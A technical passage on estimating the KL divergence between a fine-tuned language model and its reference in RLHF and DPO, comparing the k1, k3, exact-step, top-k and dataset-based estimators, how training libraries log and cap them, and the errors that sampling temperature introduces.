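| TRL, GRPO | k3 | Average over response tokens in the loss | None documented |
| verl, KL penalty | k1, k2 or k3 | Returns one value per token | 10 for k3, none for k1 or k2 |
| TorchRL, GRPO | k3 | Average over all positions | None |
| NeMo RL | k3 by default | Returns one value per token | 10 by default |

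TRL's PPO trainer comes closest to measuring KL at the sequence level. It logs the mean KL from the reference and the mean penalty, which is β times the sum of the token values, so dividing the penalty by β gives nats per response. The documentation describes k3 as the lower-variance option and quotes Schulman's "strictly better". Users can't select k2 for the penalty because TRL uses it only for logging.

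TRL's GRPO trainer sets β to zero by default and logs a KL value only if the user changes that default. The documentation describes the logged value as an average over generated completions but does not specify whether longer completions count for more, or whether the unit is nats per token or nats per response. For OpenRLHF, Shah and colleagues list a kl_estimator setting, which selects k1, and a separate switch that moves the KL term into the loss. Readers therefore cannot identify the formula from a report that names only the library.

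TorchRL averages its KL estimate over every position, including masked ones such as the prompt and padding, where it sets the log-probabilities to zero under both models. A 100-token response with a total of 6.76 nats would appear as 0.017 in a row of 400 positions, although its average per response token is 0.068. More padding would lower the logged value even if the model did not change. An optional filter can lower it further. The filter uses k2 to find tokens whose probability has changed a lot since the responses were generated, and these tokens also count as zeros in the logged KL. A separate TorchRL function, *k3_kl_token_estimate*, returns the value for each token, so the user can add them up correctly.

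The caps in verl and NeMo RL introduce a bias. verl first limits the log of the ratio to between −20 and 20, which prevents numerical overflow, and then limits k3 itself to 10. A token reaches this cap if the reference is more than about 14 times as likely as the policy to produce it, or the policy is more than about 60,000 times as likely as the reference. Since k3 is never negative, the cap can only lower the estimate. In the suppressed-token example, the rare value of 99,987 becomes 10, and the expected value falls from 0.105 to 0.005 nats. This is about 95% too low, and more samples would not correct it.

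Capping k3 is a sensible tradeoff during training, where a single value of 99,987 could ruin an update. But when k3 is used to measure KL, the cap removes the large values that make the estimator unbiased. verl does not cap k1, and NeMo RL exposes both limits as parameters.

Some logged values with "KL" in their names do not involve the reference model. In verl, actor/ppo_kl is a token average that compares the current policy with the version that generated the responses, and TRL's policy/approxkl_avg compares consecutive versions of the policy. Both can stay close to zero throughout a run while the policy drifts many nats from the reference.

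### Why training results do not settle the choice

Shah and colleagues show that an estimator with the correct mean can still have the wrong gradient. They tested k1 and k3 in the two usual places for a KL penalty: the reward, where the trainer subtracts the estimate as a plain number, and the loss, where the trainer differentiates through it. Of the four combinations, only k1 in the reward gives an unbiased gradient of the sequence-level KL, and training with it was stable. k1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without restraining the policy, and some runs became unstable. k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every penalty strength they tried. k3 in the loss, the configuration that GRPO made popular, trained stably, but its gradient is that of a token-level forward KL. With Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics problems at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward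 outperformed k3 in the loss by a relative average of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. Adding either estimator to both the reward and the loss also corrects the gradient when the responses come from the current policy. verl has another option that keeps the value of k3 but substitutes the gradient of k2, which on average equals the gradient of the next-token KL. Measuring a finished DPO model requires only the estimator's value, so these training results are not evidence for or against using k3 there.

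## Summing exact next-token divergences

k1, k2 and k3 use one token per step, the one the policy happened to sample. But a language model can't give that token a probability without first scoring its whole vocabulary, so both models have already computed everything needed for the exact next-token KL. Amini and colleagues propose using it. They sample responses from the policy, as for k1, and at each position replace the sampled token's log-ratio with the exact KL between the two next-token distributions. They call the result the Rao-Blackwellized estimator, after a theorem from the 1940s about improving an estimator by averaging out part of its randomness. A plainer name is the exact-step estimator. Only the individual steps are exact. The total is still an estimate, because the prefixes come from a sample.

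### The algorithm

1. Sample responses from the policy exactly as for k1 and keep the token IDs.
2. Run the IDs through both models and take the full next-token distributions at every position.
3. At each position t, compute D_t = Σ_v π(v|s_t) · [log π(v|s_t) − log π_ref(v|s_t)], where v runs over the whole vocabulary, including the end token.
4. Add up D_1 to D_T. The last term belongs to the step at which the policy ended the response.
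5. Average over the responses to each prompt, then over prompts.

The sampled token no longer contributes its own log-ratio and only determines the prefix for the next step. In the two-token example, the first step always contributes 0.131 nats. The second contributes another 0.131 after an A and nothing after a B. The estimate is 0.262 for AA and AB and 0.131 for BA and BB. Its mean is 0.229 nats, the true KL. Its standard deviation is 0.057 nats, compared with 0.673 for k1 and 0.099 for k3 summed over tokens. k1 would need about 140 times as many responses to reach the same precision.

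### Unbiased and never negative, but not always less noisy

By the chain rule, the expected sum of D_1 to D_T equals the true KL, so the exact-step estimator is unbiased. It also can't be negative, because every D_t is a KL divergence.

The effect on noise is less simple. For a single step, the law of total variance splits the variance of the token log-ratio into two parts:

Var(token log-ratio) = Var(D_t) + E[ variance of the token log-ratio after a given prefix ]

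The second part can't be negative, so D_t never varies more than the log-ratio it replaces. This holds for a single step but not, in general, for the whole response. Amini and colleagues state a theorem that extends it to the whole response, and the abstract of the conference version, *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, also describes the estimator as provably no noisier than k1. But the proof redraws the response separately for each step and then treats the redrawn tokens as if they belonged to one response. In a real response, a low log-ratio at one step can offset a high one later, and the exact-step estimator can remove one of them while keeping the other.

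For example, a policy starts with *a* or *b*, each with probability ½, while the reference gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. After *a*, the policy always continues with *c*, to which the reference gives a probability of 0.25. After *b*, the two models agree.

| Response | Probability | k1 | Exact-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then c | ½ | 0.92 | 1.61 |
| b, then any continuation | ½ | 0.92 | 0.22 |

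Both estimators have a mean of 0.92 nats, but k1 gives this value every time and the exact-step estimator never does. When the first token is a, k1 adds a log-ratio of −0.47 to one of 1.39, which gives the same total as when the first token is b. The exact-step estimator starts with 0.22 in both cases, so nothing offsets the 1.39 added after a.

In general, k1 is the exact-step sum plus token noise, meaning the total difference between each sampled log-ratio and its D_t. Therefore

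Var(k1) = Var(exact-step) + Var(token noise) + 2 · Cov(exact-step, token noise)

The exact-step estimator is noisier than k1 only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh the variance of the token noise. For this to happen, tokens with unusually low log-ratios must systematically lead to prefixes where the models differ more. The example was built to have this property, but whether a trained model has it must be measured.

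### The test on a DPO model

Amini and colleagues used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews as the reference. They sampled four responses to each training prompt and formed all six pairs. They used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive response in each pair, then trained the policy on these preferences with DPO, using 5,000 examples from the IMDb training set.

They took 512 reviews from the evaluation set and used the first two to eight tokens of each as a prompt. They drew 4,000 responses per prompt, about two million in total, and divided them into groups of M to measure how much the estimates varied between groups. The table gives the mean and standard deviation in nats.

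| Estimator | M = 1 | M = 5 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Horvitz–Thompson | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3, whole response | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Best-weighted correction | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Exact-step | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The number of responses an estimator needs is proportional to its variance, and (0.16/0.11)² is 2.1, so switching to the exact-step estimator reduces variance about as much as doubling the sample. Because the published figures have only two decimals, the true factor could be from 1.8 to 2.5. Rounding matters even more in the column for M = 10, which seems to show a larger gain.

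For one response, k1's standard deviation was about 3.6 nats, as calculated earlier. The same conversion gives about 2.5 nats for the exact-step estimator, so the exact sum removed about half of k1's variance, far less than in the two-token example.

The best-weighted correction, whose weight they fitted on 1,000 samples, gave no visible gain, as the earlier calculation predicted.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator comes from survey sampling. It counts each distinct response once and weights its log-ratio by π(y|x) divided by the probability that the response appears at least once among M samples. That probability is 1 − (1 − π(y|x))^M, which is almost exactly M · π(y|x) when a response is as improbable as most full reviews. The weight is then about 1/M, so the estimator reduces to k1.

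k3 had a standard deviation 16 times that of k1 and a mean 0.48 nats too low. Since k3 minus k1 is r − 1, the ratio π_ref/π must have averaged about 0.52 in the sample instead of 1. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability in computing the ratio. Missing responses could also account for some of it. For a prompt with a KL of 10 nats, the normal approximation implies that half of the ratio's mean comes from about one response in 260,000, and 4,000 responses have less than a 2% chance of including one.

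The failure depended strongly on the prompt. Amini and colleagues plot estimates for a positive, a neutral and a negative prompt, and k3's spread was extremely large for the last two. After a neutral or negative opening, the reference often generates a negative review, which DPO has trained the policy to avoid. When the policy generates one anyway, the ratio is enormous. Larger samples are more likely to include such reviews, so collecting more data can make k3 look worse.

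This experiment applied k3 to whole responses, so it doesn't show how much the exact-step estimator gains over k3 summed over tokens, which is the usual form in RLHF code. The summed version should come much closer to the exact-step estimator when the divergence is spread over many tokens. It would still miss rare tokens with large ratios, which the exact step includes. In the earlier example of a token whose probability falls from 0.1 to one in a million, D_t is 0.105 whichever token the policy samples.

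In RLHF training on the same sentiment task, five runs with the exact-step gradient of the KL consistently reached high reward at moderate KL, while five runs with the k1 gradient varied widely. Amini and colleagues also trained 18 models with each method at β between 0.01 and 0.1. About three quarters of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL were trained with the exact-step gradient.

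### The noise that remains

The exact-step estimator averages over the next token but not over the prefixes, so it helps little when a response's early tokens determine how far the models diverge afterward. For example, the earlier policy behaves like the reference half the time and gives one fixed response the other half. If that response has 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1 under the reference, the exact-step estimate is about 90 nats when the policy gives the fixed response and 0.6 nats for most other responses. The estimator's standard deviation is 44.5 nats, only slightly below the 46 nats for k1.

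Very rare responses also remain a problem. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-thousand response with a log-ratio of 1,000 nats, suppose the first token accounts for 20 of those nats. Every sample will include the first token's contribution of about 0.02 nats, because D_1 covers the whole vocabulary. The remaining 0.98 nats come from prefixes that a small sample will probably miss.

The exact-step estimator also doesn't reduce the variation between prompts, which often matters more. Suppose the KL has a standard deviation of 5 nats across prompts, and we sample one response to each. Reducing the standard deviation within a prompt from 3.6 to 2.5 nats then lowers the overall standard error by only about 10%. The full factor of two applies only to a fixed set of prompts.

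Responses from the wrong sampler still distort the exact-step estimate, though often less than they distort k1, because only the prefixes are wrong. In the two-token example, always choosing the policy's most likely token gives an exact-step estimate of 0.262 nats, much closer to the true 0.229 than k1's 0.811. However, the exact-step estimate is never negative, so errors can be harder to notice. Responses from the reference give a plausible 0.196, whereas k1 gives −0.216, which would have raised suspicion. Computing k1 on the same responses is therefore a useful check, because the two estimates differ only by token noise, which averages zero, if the responses come from the policy.

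### Arithmetic is cheap, memory less so

Amini and colleagues argue that computing the exact sum doesn't change the asymptotic running time. A model's last layer turns an internal vector of d numbers into one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry, which takes about d multiplications per entry. The exact KL adds only a few operations per entry, a tiny fraction of the work when d = 4,096. The k1 estimator also needs all the logits, because turning the sampled token's logit into a probability requires a sum over the vocabulary.

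Memory is the more serious objection. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reports that modern models typically have vocabularies of 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 4 bytes per logit, the logits for a 1,000-token response take 0.6 GB per model, so a batch of 32 responses takes 38 GB for both models. k1 needs only two numbers per token. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models*, call the exact sum's memory use prohibitive for RLHF training.

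But the program doesn't have to hold all the logits at once. Write a_v for the policy's logit for token v and b_v for the reference's. Then

D_t = Σ_v e^(a_v) · (a_v − b_v) / Σ_v e^(a_v) − log Σ_v e^(a_v) + log Σ_v e^(b_v)

This needs only three running sums, so the program can process the vocabulary in chunks and discard each chunk after use. In practice, it also subtracts the largest logit to avoid overflow. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) describes a GPU routine of this kind, which gives the same result as the full sum without storing all the logits.

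A simpler option is to process a limited number of positions at a time, as in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). With 128 positions and the vocabulary above, the logits of both models take about 150 MB, however long the response is. In Beam's training system, this took about as long as the version that uses only sampled tokens.

The Beam system recomputes the logits during the backward pass to obtain gradients for training. Measuring a finished DPO model requires no gradients, so the program can delete the logits once it has reduced them to a single number, D_t. Memory is therefore rarely a good reason to avoid the exact sum here.

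### Keeping only the top k tokens

Another way to save memory is to keep only the k most likely tokens at each step. The result depends on how the remaining tokens are handled. Suppose the reference gives its most likely token a probability of 0.95, while the policy gives that token 0.90 and doubles the probability of every other token. The exact next-token KL is 0.021 nats. The table shows four approximations with k = 1, an extreme choice that makes the differences easy to see.

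| Treatment of the other tokens | Result (nats) | Error in general |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | −0.049 | Too high or too low |
| Drop them and rescale the rest to sum to 1 | 0 | Too high or too low |
| Merge them into one token | 0.021 | Never too high |
| Add the log-ratio if the policy samples one | −0.049 or 0.644, mean 0.021 | None on average |

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) warns that the rescaled version is a different quantity, not a more efficient way to compute the full KL. The rescaled version ignores any probability that moves between the top tokens and the rest, which is the only change in this example. It does save memory in training. With k = 256, peak memory for training small probes on GPT-2's internal states fell from 16.3 to 4.7 GB, but the probes' final-layer KL rose from 0.043 to 0.054.

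*Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that merging the other tokens into one gives a lower bound on the next-token KL. The shortfall equals the policy's total probability for the merged tokens times the KL between the two models' distributions within that group. It is zero here because the policy doubled the probability of every merged token.

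The last row follows *EMA Policy Gradient*, which computes the top k terms exactly and uses the sampled token for the rest. The estimate stays unbiased, but it can be negative with plain log-ratios.

A small k can cover most of the probability. For that reason, *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) chose k = 16 to approximate the forward KL, using 144 MiB per batch. But high coverage doesn't guarantee an accurate KL. If the tokens outside the top k have 1% of the policy's probability and an average log-ratio of 3, leaving out their terms loses 0.03 nats per step, or 6 nats over 200 tokens. Sampling more responses won't correct this error.

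Top-k isn't necessarily faster either. *JuDi* (2026) timed both and found that even the fastest top-k version took 1.8 times as long as the full-vocabulary KL. Finding the largest entries and collecting them from scattered memory locations took more time than the shorter sum saved. Top-k makes most sense when a model server returns only a few log-probabilities per step. Even then, the reference's list may lack some of the policy's top tokens, so one has to request the same tokens from both models.

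### Use since publication

Amini and colleagues wrote that the open-source RLHF libraries they cited, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, lacked their estimator. In 2026, related calculations appear in work on distillation, where a student model, in place of the policy, learns to match a teacher, in place of the reference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* and *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* both use full-vocabulary routines for distillation. Wang and colleagues judge their own top-k method for reinforcement learning against the exact-step estimator and report that the two track closely.

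These results show that the calculation is practical, but not how much it would reduce the noise for a larger DPO model. The factor of two comes from one small model writing film reviews. The gain could be smaller for a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step, because there is little token noise to remove. It could be larger for a policy with many plausible next tokens, provided the next-token KLs don't depend much on the prefix. Since the same logits give both k1 and the exact-step estimate, anyone measuring a new model can compare the two standard errors.

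## Reading the divergence off the preference dataset

All the estimators so far need new responses from the policy. The option that takes the least compute uses the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses in the preference dataset, which DPO training already computes. These log-ratios are also convenient for comparing checkpoints, because the responses stay the same throughout the run, so any change in their average log-ratio comes from the policy rather than from a new random sample.

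Under favorable conditions, this average even gives the right KL. Suppose the stored responses came from the reference, and the log-ratio L is normal with mean K and variance 2K over the policy's responses, as in the approximation used for k1. Switching to the reference's responses multiplies the density at each value of L by e^(−L). This moves the mean from K to −K and leaves the variance unchanged, so reversing the sign of the average log-ratio on the stored responses gives the reverse KL. Early in training, when the two models are still close, the forward and reverse KL nearly agree even if L isn't normal. The estimate becomes unreliable when the policy moves toward responses that the dataset doesn't contain.

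### Undoing the β in training logs

DPO trainers usually log β times the average log-ratio as a reward, because the derivation of DPO equates the two quantities up to a constant for each prompt. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* logs `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected` in this form. Dividing them by β gives the average log-ratios in nats. A logged reward of −0.5 means an average log-ratio of −5 nats at β = 0.1 but −25 nats at β = 0.02, so logged rewards from runs with different β are not comparable.

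In the forum thread *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a user asks what it means that rewards/chosen rose to 15 and rewards/rejected fell to −35. Dividing by β converts these rewards to log-ratios, which would be +150 and −350 nats at β = 0.1, or +30 and −70 nats at β = 0.5.

The conversion can be checked without knowing β. The Hugging Face trainer also logs logps/chosen, the policy's average log-probability for the chosen responses. By default, the reference is the model as it was before training, so subtracting the initial value of logps/chosen from a later value on the same evaluation set gives the average log-ratio in nats. This doesn't work if the user has set the trainer to update the reference during the run.

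Other software may scale its metrics differently. The DPO guide for Tinker, Thinking Machines' training service, includes a sample log with a chosen reward of 0.0536 and a rejected reward of 0.0322. The difference is 0.0215, but the logged margin is 0.0021, about a tenth of that. Because −log σ is convex, the average loss can't be lower than −log σ of the average margin. A margin of 0.0021 would require a loss of at least 0.692, but the logged loss is 0.684. A margin of 0.0215 requires only 0.682. The logged rewards therefore already include β, and the margin appears to include it twice, with β = 0.1.

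### Chosen responses as samples from the reference

In their 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues interpret the average log-ratio on chosen responses as a forward KL with its sign reversed. Their argument is that people usually fine-tune the reference on the chosen responses before DPO begins. If the reference has learned to imitate them well, the chosen responses are distributed like its own samples, and

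−(average log-ratio on chosen responses) ≈ KL(π_ref‖π)

This explains why DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones. If the chosen responses are typical of the reference model, their average log-ratio has to fall as the policy moves away from it.

Rafailov and colleagues computed this quantity on held-out data and plotted its square root against win rates judged by GPT-4. Win rates rose and then fell as the estimated forward KL grew, much as they did with the KL measured on sampled responses. This is good evidence that the held-out estimate, which takes little compute, tracks drift within a family of similar runs. Held-out data matters because training directly changes the probabilities of the training responses, so those responses may no longer represent others from the same source.

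However, the assumption about the chosen responses is questionable. Song and colleagues argue that it is more realistic to treat both responses in a pair as samples from the reference, since people often generate pairs that way before labelling them. The chosen responses are then a selected half of the reference's output, and the selection favors responses that DPO makes more likely.

The size of the resulting error is easy to work out. If both responses come from the reference, the average over all of them estimates the forward KL:

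KL(π_ref‖π) ≈ −½ · (average log-ratio on chosen + average log-ratio on rejected)

Using only the chosen responses underestimates the forward KL by half the average margin. If the log-ratios average −4 nats on chosen responses and −16 on rejected ones, the chosen responses alone give an estimate of 4 nats, while both together give 10. The combined average may also be biased if the pair is not a random sample, such as when someone generated several responses and kept only the best and the worst.

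A positive average log-ratio is a clear sign that the stored responses did not come from the reference. If they had, its expected value would be minus the forward KL, which can't be positive. Both rewards in the Thinking Machines log are positive, and with β = 0.1 the log-ratio averages +0.43 nats over the 255 pairs (510 responses). For responses drawn from the reference, the Markov bound used earlier for negative k1 values, with the two models swapped, limits the probability of an average this high to e^(−510 × 0.43), or less than e^(−200), so these responses almost certainly did not come from the reference.

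In general, by the identity given earlier for other samplers, the average with its sign reversed equals the stored responses' divergence from the policy minus their divergence from the reference. It measures how much worse the policy is than the reference at predicting the dataset.

### Exact next-token divergences along stored responses

In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) use a measure they call sequential KL. They take a response from the dataset, compute the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at every position, and sum the results. The calculation is the same as in the exact-step estimator, except that the prefixes come from the dataset.

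"Token-level Direct Preference Optimization" trains GPT-2 Large with DPO on IMDb film reviews at β = 0.1 and tracks the sequential KL divergence between the model and its reference, which grew much faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. The paper concludes that DPO does not control divergence well on rejected responses, and proposes a method, TDPO, that adds the difference between the two sequential KLs to the loss.

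Like the exact-step estimator, sequential KL covers the whole vocabulary at each step, so it registers probability that moves to tokens the dataset doesn't contain. What it estimates depends on its direction and on where the prefixes came from:

| Next-token KL | Prefixes sampled from | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to policy | Reference | Forward KL |
| Policy to reference | Policy | Reverse KL |
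| Policy to reference | Reference | Neither |
| Either | Some other source | Neither |

The published TDPO code and the formula in the caption of the main curves both put the reference first in the KL divergence. With prefixes from the reference, this would estimate the forward KL. But an appendix separately plots curves labelled "forward KL", so the direction of the main curves is unclear.

The sequential KL grows faster on rejected responses, but even a large value there can coexist with a small reverse KL. The reverse KL weights each prefix by how often the policy produces it. DPO trains the policy to avoid rejected responses, so it may rarely reach the later prefixes where the two models differ most.

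### Comparing two methods on the same responses

*AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses stored responses to compare its training method with an earlier one, *SimPO* (2024). SimPO's loss takes the difference between the policy's average log-probability per token on the chosen and rejected responses, then subtracts a fixed target margin. It doesn't use the reference model, so training produces no log-ratios and measuring drift requires an extra pass through the reference. AlphaDPO adjusts the margin for each pair according to the difference in log-ratios, weighted by α, and reduces to SimPO at α = 0.

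Wu and colleagues plot "KL divergence" during training, separately for chosen and rejected responses. As α increases, the KL of AlphaDPO stays level or falls slightly compared with SimPO, and they take this as evidence of better KL control. They refer to TDPO's design but give no formula for the curves. Elsewhere they approximate sequential KL by the log-ratio of the whole response. The main text puts the reference in the numerator, which gives the right sign for a forward KL, but the appendix puts the policy there, which reverses the sign.

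Even with the correct sign, the approximation holds only on average over responses sampled from the reference. In the two-token example, the response AA has a forward sequential KL of 0.288 nats, but the log-ratio of its reference probability to its policy probability is −0.811. The gap between the sequential KL and the log-ratio will usually be systematic for chosen and rejected responses, since DPO tends to increase the difference between their log-ratios.

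Both methods start from the same model and use the same pairs, so a lower curve still suggests that the policy has changed less on those responses. It doesn't show that the policy's own responses are closer to the reference, because the two methods may have moved probability to different responses outside the dataset.

### Why stored responses cannot bound the reverse KL

Two policies can have the same DPO loss but give very different probabilities to a response outside the dataset. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The dataset compares only the first two, and 75% of the labels prefer the first. A "near" policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.735, 0.245 and 0.02. A "far" policy gives them 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. Both make the first response three times as likely as the second, so they have the same DPO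 loss at any β, and at β = 1 both minimize it.

| Quantity (nats) | Near policy | Far policy |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of first response | 0.41 | −0.49 |
| Log-ratio of second response | −0.69 | −1.59 |
| Log-ratio of third response | 0 | 3.40 |
| Sign-reversed average, chosen only | −0.13 | 0.77 |
| Sign-reversed average, chosen and rejected | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| Forward KL | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Reverse KL | 0.13 | 1.73 |

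The average over chosen and rejected responses is close to the forward KL for both policies. The average over chosen responses alone is negative for the near policy, although a KL divergence cannot be negative. For the far policy, both averages are well below the reverse KL, because most of the reverse KL comes from the third response.

The log-ratios of the stored responses are not enough to correct for this. Both are negative under the far policy, so the missing probability must have gone to other responses, but we can't tell from the log-ratios how it is distributed among them. Suppose the third response is a group of responses with a total reference probability of 0.02. If the far policy spreads its 0.60 over the group in the same proportions as the reference, the reverse KL is 1.73 nats. If it puts all 0.60 on one member with a reference probability of one in a million, the reverse KL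 is 7.7 nats. The log-ratios of the stored responses are identical in both cases. With real data, it is hard even to notice that probability is missing, because the stored responses are a tiny fraction of what either model can write.

Sequential KL would do better in this example if each response were a single token, because it would include the third response exactly. It fails when the policy's responses depart from the stored ones and keep diverging from the reference afterward. The earlier policy, for example, behaves like the reference half the time and otherwise gives one fixed 40-token response, each token of which has probability 0.1 under the reference. Nearly all responses from the reference depart from the fixed one within a token or two, and the next-token KL from policy to reference along them adds up to about 0.8 nats on average. The true reverse KL is about 45 nats, almost all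 of it from later tokens that the stored responses never reach.

Song and colleagues' proof that DPO has no KL ceiling shows how little the log-ratios of the stored responses can change when a policy moves far from its reference. The proof uses three responses, of which the reference can produce only two. It starts from the policy that is optimal for the true rewards and allows DPO's implied rewards a mean squared error of ε. It then multiplies the probabilities of the two covered responses by e^(−√ε/β) and gives the remainder to the third. With √ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the third response receives 9.5% of the probability. The log-ratios of the covered responses fall by only 0.1 nats each, and since they fall equally, the DPO loss doesn't change. But the reverse KL is infinite, because the reference gives the third response zero probability.

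If the third response had a tiny reference probability instead of zero, the reverse KL would be finite. The response would add 8.5 nats at a reference probability of 10^−40 and 87 nats at 10^−400. In both cases, the change on the stored responses would still be 0.1 nats.

An accurate forward KL wouldn't solve the problem, because it can be much larger or much smaller than the reverse KL. In a second construction, Song and colleagues show that the forward KL of a DPO policy can also be arbitrarily large. Suppose all responses are equally good, but DPO overestimates the reward of one of them by 10, and the reference gives that response a probability of one in 10,000. The mean squared error of the rewards is only 0.01. At β = 0.1, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the overrated response. The forward KL is about 91 nats, while the reverse KL is log(10,000), or 9.2 nats. Nearly all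 stored samples from the reference would have log-ratios near −91, which is enough to tell that something had gone wrong, but the KL estimated from them would be about ten times the reverse KL.

In actual training, probability also moves to sequences outside the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues built a small decision tree with three choices at each step and a dataset of one preference pair. They fine-tuned a recurrent network on the preferred path, then trained it with DPO and two related methods. The probability of both paths in the dataset fell, and some paths outside it gained substantial probability.

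Whether such a shift is harmful depends on how well the model generalizes. Song and colleagues ran one experiment with 100 possible responses that shared 16 features, where the preference data covered 50 of the responses. DPO lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response, which was not in the data. In another experiment, with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of responses outside the data, although the data contained no information about their quality. Falling log-ratios on stored responses can therefore accompany either outcome.

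### Reweighting the stored responses

A natural remedy is importance weighting, the correction described earlier for responses from a known distribution. If the stored responses came from the reference, the weight on each log-ratio is w = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and the estimate requires no new responses.

The difficulty is that a few responses carry almost all the weight. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted responses that would be as informative. As a fraction of the actual number, it is

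(mean of w)² / (mean of w²)

with both means taken over the reference's responses. The mean of w is 1. The mean of w² over the reference's responses equals the mean of w over the policy's responses, or E[e^L]. If L is normal with mean K and variance 2K, this is e^(K + K), so the effective fraction is e^(−2K).

| True KL (nats) | Effective fraction | Stored responses equivalent to 100 new ones |
|---|---|---|
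| 0.005 | 99% | 101 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 270 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 5,500 |
| 6.76 | 1 in 750,000 | 75 million |

Reweighting is reasonable while the policy is within about half a nat of the reference, but quickly becomes useless beyond that. The preference dataset that Song and colleagues used for summarization has 92,900 training pairs, or about 186,000 responses. For a policy with a KL of 6.76 nats, a dataset of that size would be worth about a quarter of one new response.

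The failure can also be hard to notice. To stabilize the estimate, people often divide by the sum of the weights. This makes the estimate a weighted average of the stored log-ratios, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If the true KL is 6.76 nats, the largest log-ratio among 1,000 responses from the reference would typically be about 5.2 nats, so the estimate would be too low even if that one response received all the weight.

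These figures rely on the normal approximation, and the weights can be more extreme. Song and colleagues point out that a limit on the reverse KL still allows a ratio π/π_ref of about e^(KL/π(y|x)) for a single response. A policy with a KL of 5 nats could give some response a probability of 0.1 and a ratio of about e^50. A dataset sampled from the reference would almost certainly not contain that response, so reweighting the dataset could not recover it.

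Computing the weights also requires knowing the distribution that produced the stored responses. Many preference datasets contain responses from people or from several other models, and nobody recorded the probabilities of those responses. Sampling new responses from the policy avoids both problems.

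## Sampling temperature, truncation and software mismatch

New responses represent the policy only if they are drawn from its own next-token probabilities. But people running chat models usually lower the temperature or exclude unlikely tokens, and they often generate text with a different program from the one they used for training. These choices change which responses are sampled, and some can make the KL estimate negative.

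### Sampling at one temperature and scoring at another

Sampling at temperature T divides the logits by T before converting them to probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so they sum to 1. A temperature below 1 favors tokens that are already likely. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

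The standard procedure samples at temperature 1 and scores responses with the raw probabilities, meaning those computed from the undivided logits. This estimates KL(π‖π_ref).

One can also sample at temperature T and divide both models' logits by T when scoring. The result is a true KL, but between the temperature-T versions of the policy and the reference. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code, reports that the original code includes this division. In an informal test without it, the KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse. Computing the rescaled log-probability requires a sum over the vocabulary, so the sampled token's raw log-probability isn't enough.

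Sampling at temperature T but scoring with raw probabilities does not estimate a KL. The earlier identity for other samplers shows that the result is a difference between two KLs, which can have either sign. This mistake is easy to make by accident. According to the forum thread *How to get probs directly*, version 1 of vLLM, a popular program for generating text, returns log-probabilities from the model's raw output, before any post-processing. Someone who samples at temperature 0.7 and subtracts the reference's raw log-probabilities from these values is therefore scoring at temperature 1.

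Two examples show how large the error can be. In both, each step has two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 under the reference. Values in the table are in nats per token.

| Sampling and scoring | Policy (0.6, 0.4), T = 0.5 | Policy (0.9, 0.1), T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, raw scores | 0.023 | 0.116 |
| Temperature T, both models rescaled | 0.073 | 0.138 |
| Temperature T, raw scores | −0.018 | 0.195 |
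| Greedy, raw scores | −0.154 | 0.251 |

In the first example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the first token from 0.6 to 0.692. The log-ratio is log(0.6/0.7) = −0.154 for that token and log(0.4/0.3) = 0.288 for the other. The average log-ratio over samples is then 0.692 · (−0.154) + 0.308 · 0.288 = −0.018. Over 200 such tokens, the estimate would be −3.6 nats, while the true KL is 4.5 nats.

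The direction of the error depends on what training did to the likely tokens. If q is the sampler and L is the token log-ratio, then

d E_q[L] / d(1/T) = Cov_q(log π, L)

Lowering the temperature therefore raises the estimate if the policy's likely tokens have the higher log-ratios, as in the second example, where training made the policy more confident. It lowers the estimate if training spread the probability out, as in the first example. In a real model, training may have done both at different positions, in which case the errors partly cancel and the total can look plausible.

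Other estimators give different results on the same samples. k3 gives 0.020 in the first example, which happens to be close to the true value, and 0.065 in the second, which is little more than half the true value. The exact-step estimator is correct in both examples, because a wrong sampler affects it only through the prefixes, which make no difference here.

### Which temperature to measure at

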